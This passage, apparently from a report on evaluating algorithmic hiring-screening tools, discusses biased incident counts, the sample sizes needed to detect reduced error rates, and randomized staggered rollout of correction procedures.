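This kind of study shows what practitioners consider relevant and feasible. The six cases came from partners in an ethics project, who are probably more interested in the subject than most companies. In the project's final step, reviewers check whether the measures are complete and correctly described, but not whether they reduce harm.

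### Comparing outcomes with and without the procedures

None of these studies compares harm in organisations that assess, monitor and correct their systems with harm in organisations that don't. The device studies come closest, but they cover only testing before release. New York City's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. That study may help, but it could miss applicants whom employers didn't hire.

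A fair comparison between companies requires looking equally hard for harm at each. Suppose two companies each wrongly reject 100 people a year. The careful one finds and reports 80 of these errors, and the careless one finds and reports 5. By their own incident counts, the careful company looks 16 times worse. To compare their actual error rates, outsiders would have to recheck a random sample of rejections at both.

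Measuring whether a procedure reduces rare faults takes a lot of checking. About 1 in 4,000 of the screening tool's rejections is wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a procedure halves this rate, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to check about 190,000 rejections from each group. At two minutes each, that would take more than 12,000 hours. If they already suspected that the tool mishandles scans, they could check only rejections of scans, 1 in 5 of which is wrong. They would then need about 200 from each group, which would take roughly 13 hours. They would need more if the mistakes clustered at a few employers.

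A developer with many customers could run such a comparison itself. It should not withhold a fix that it knows will work, but it often has to introduce a new procedure gradually anyway. If it randomly chose which employers started the monthly check of rejections first, outsiders could compare how many wrongful rejections remained uncorrected at those employers and at the ones still waiting.
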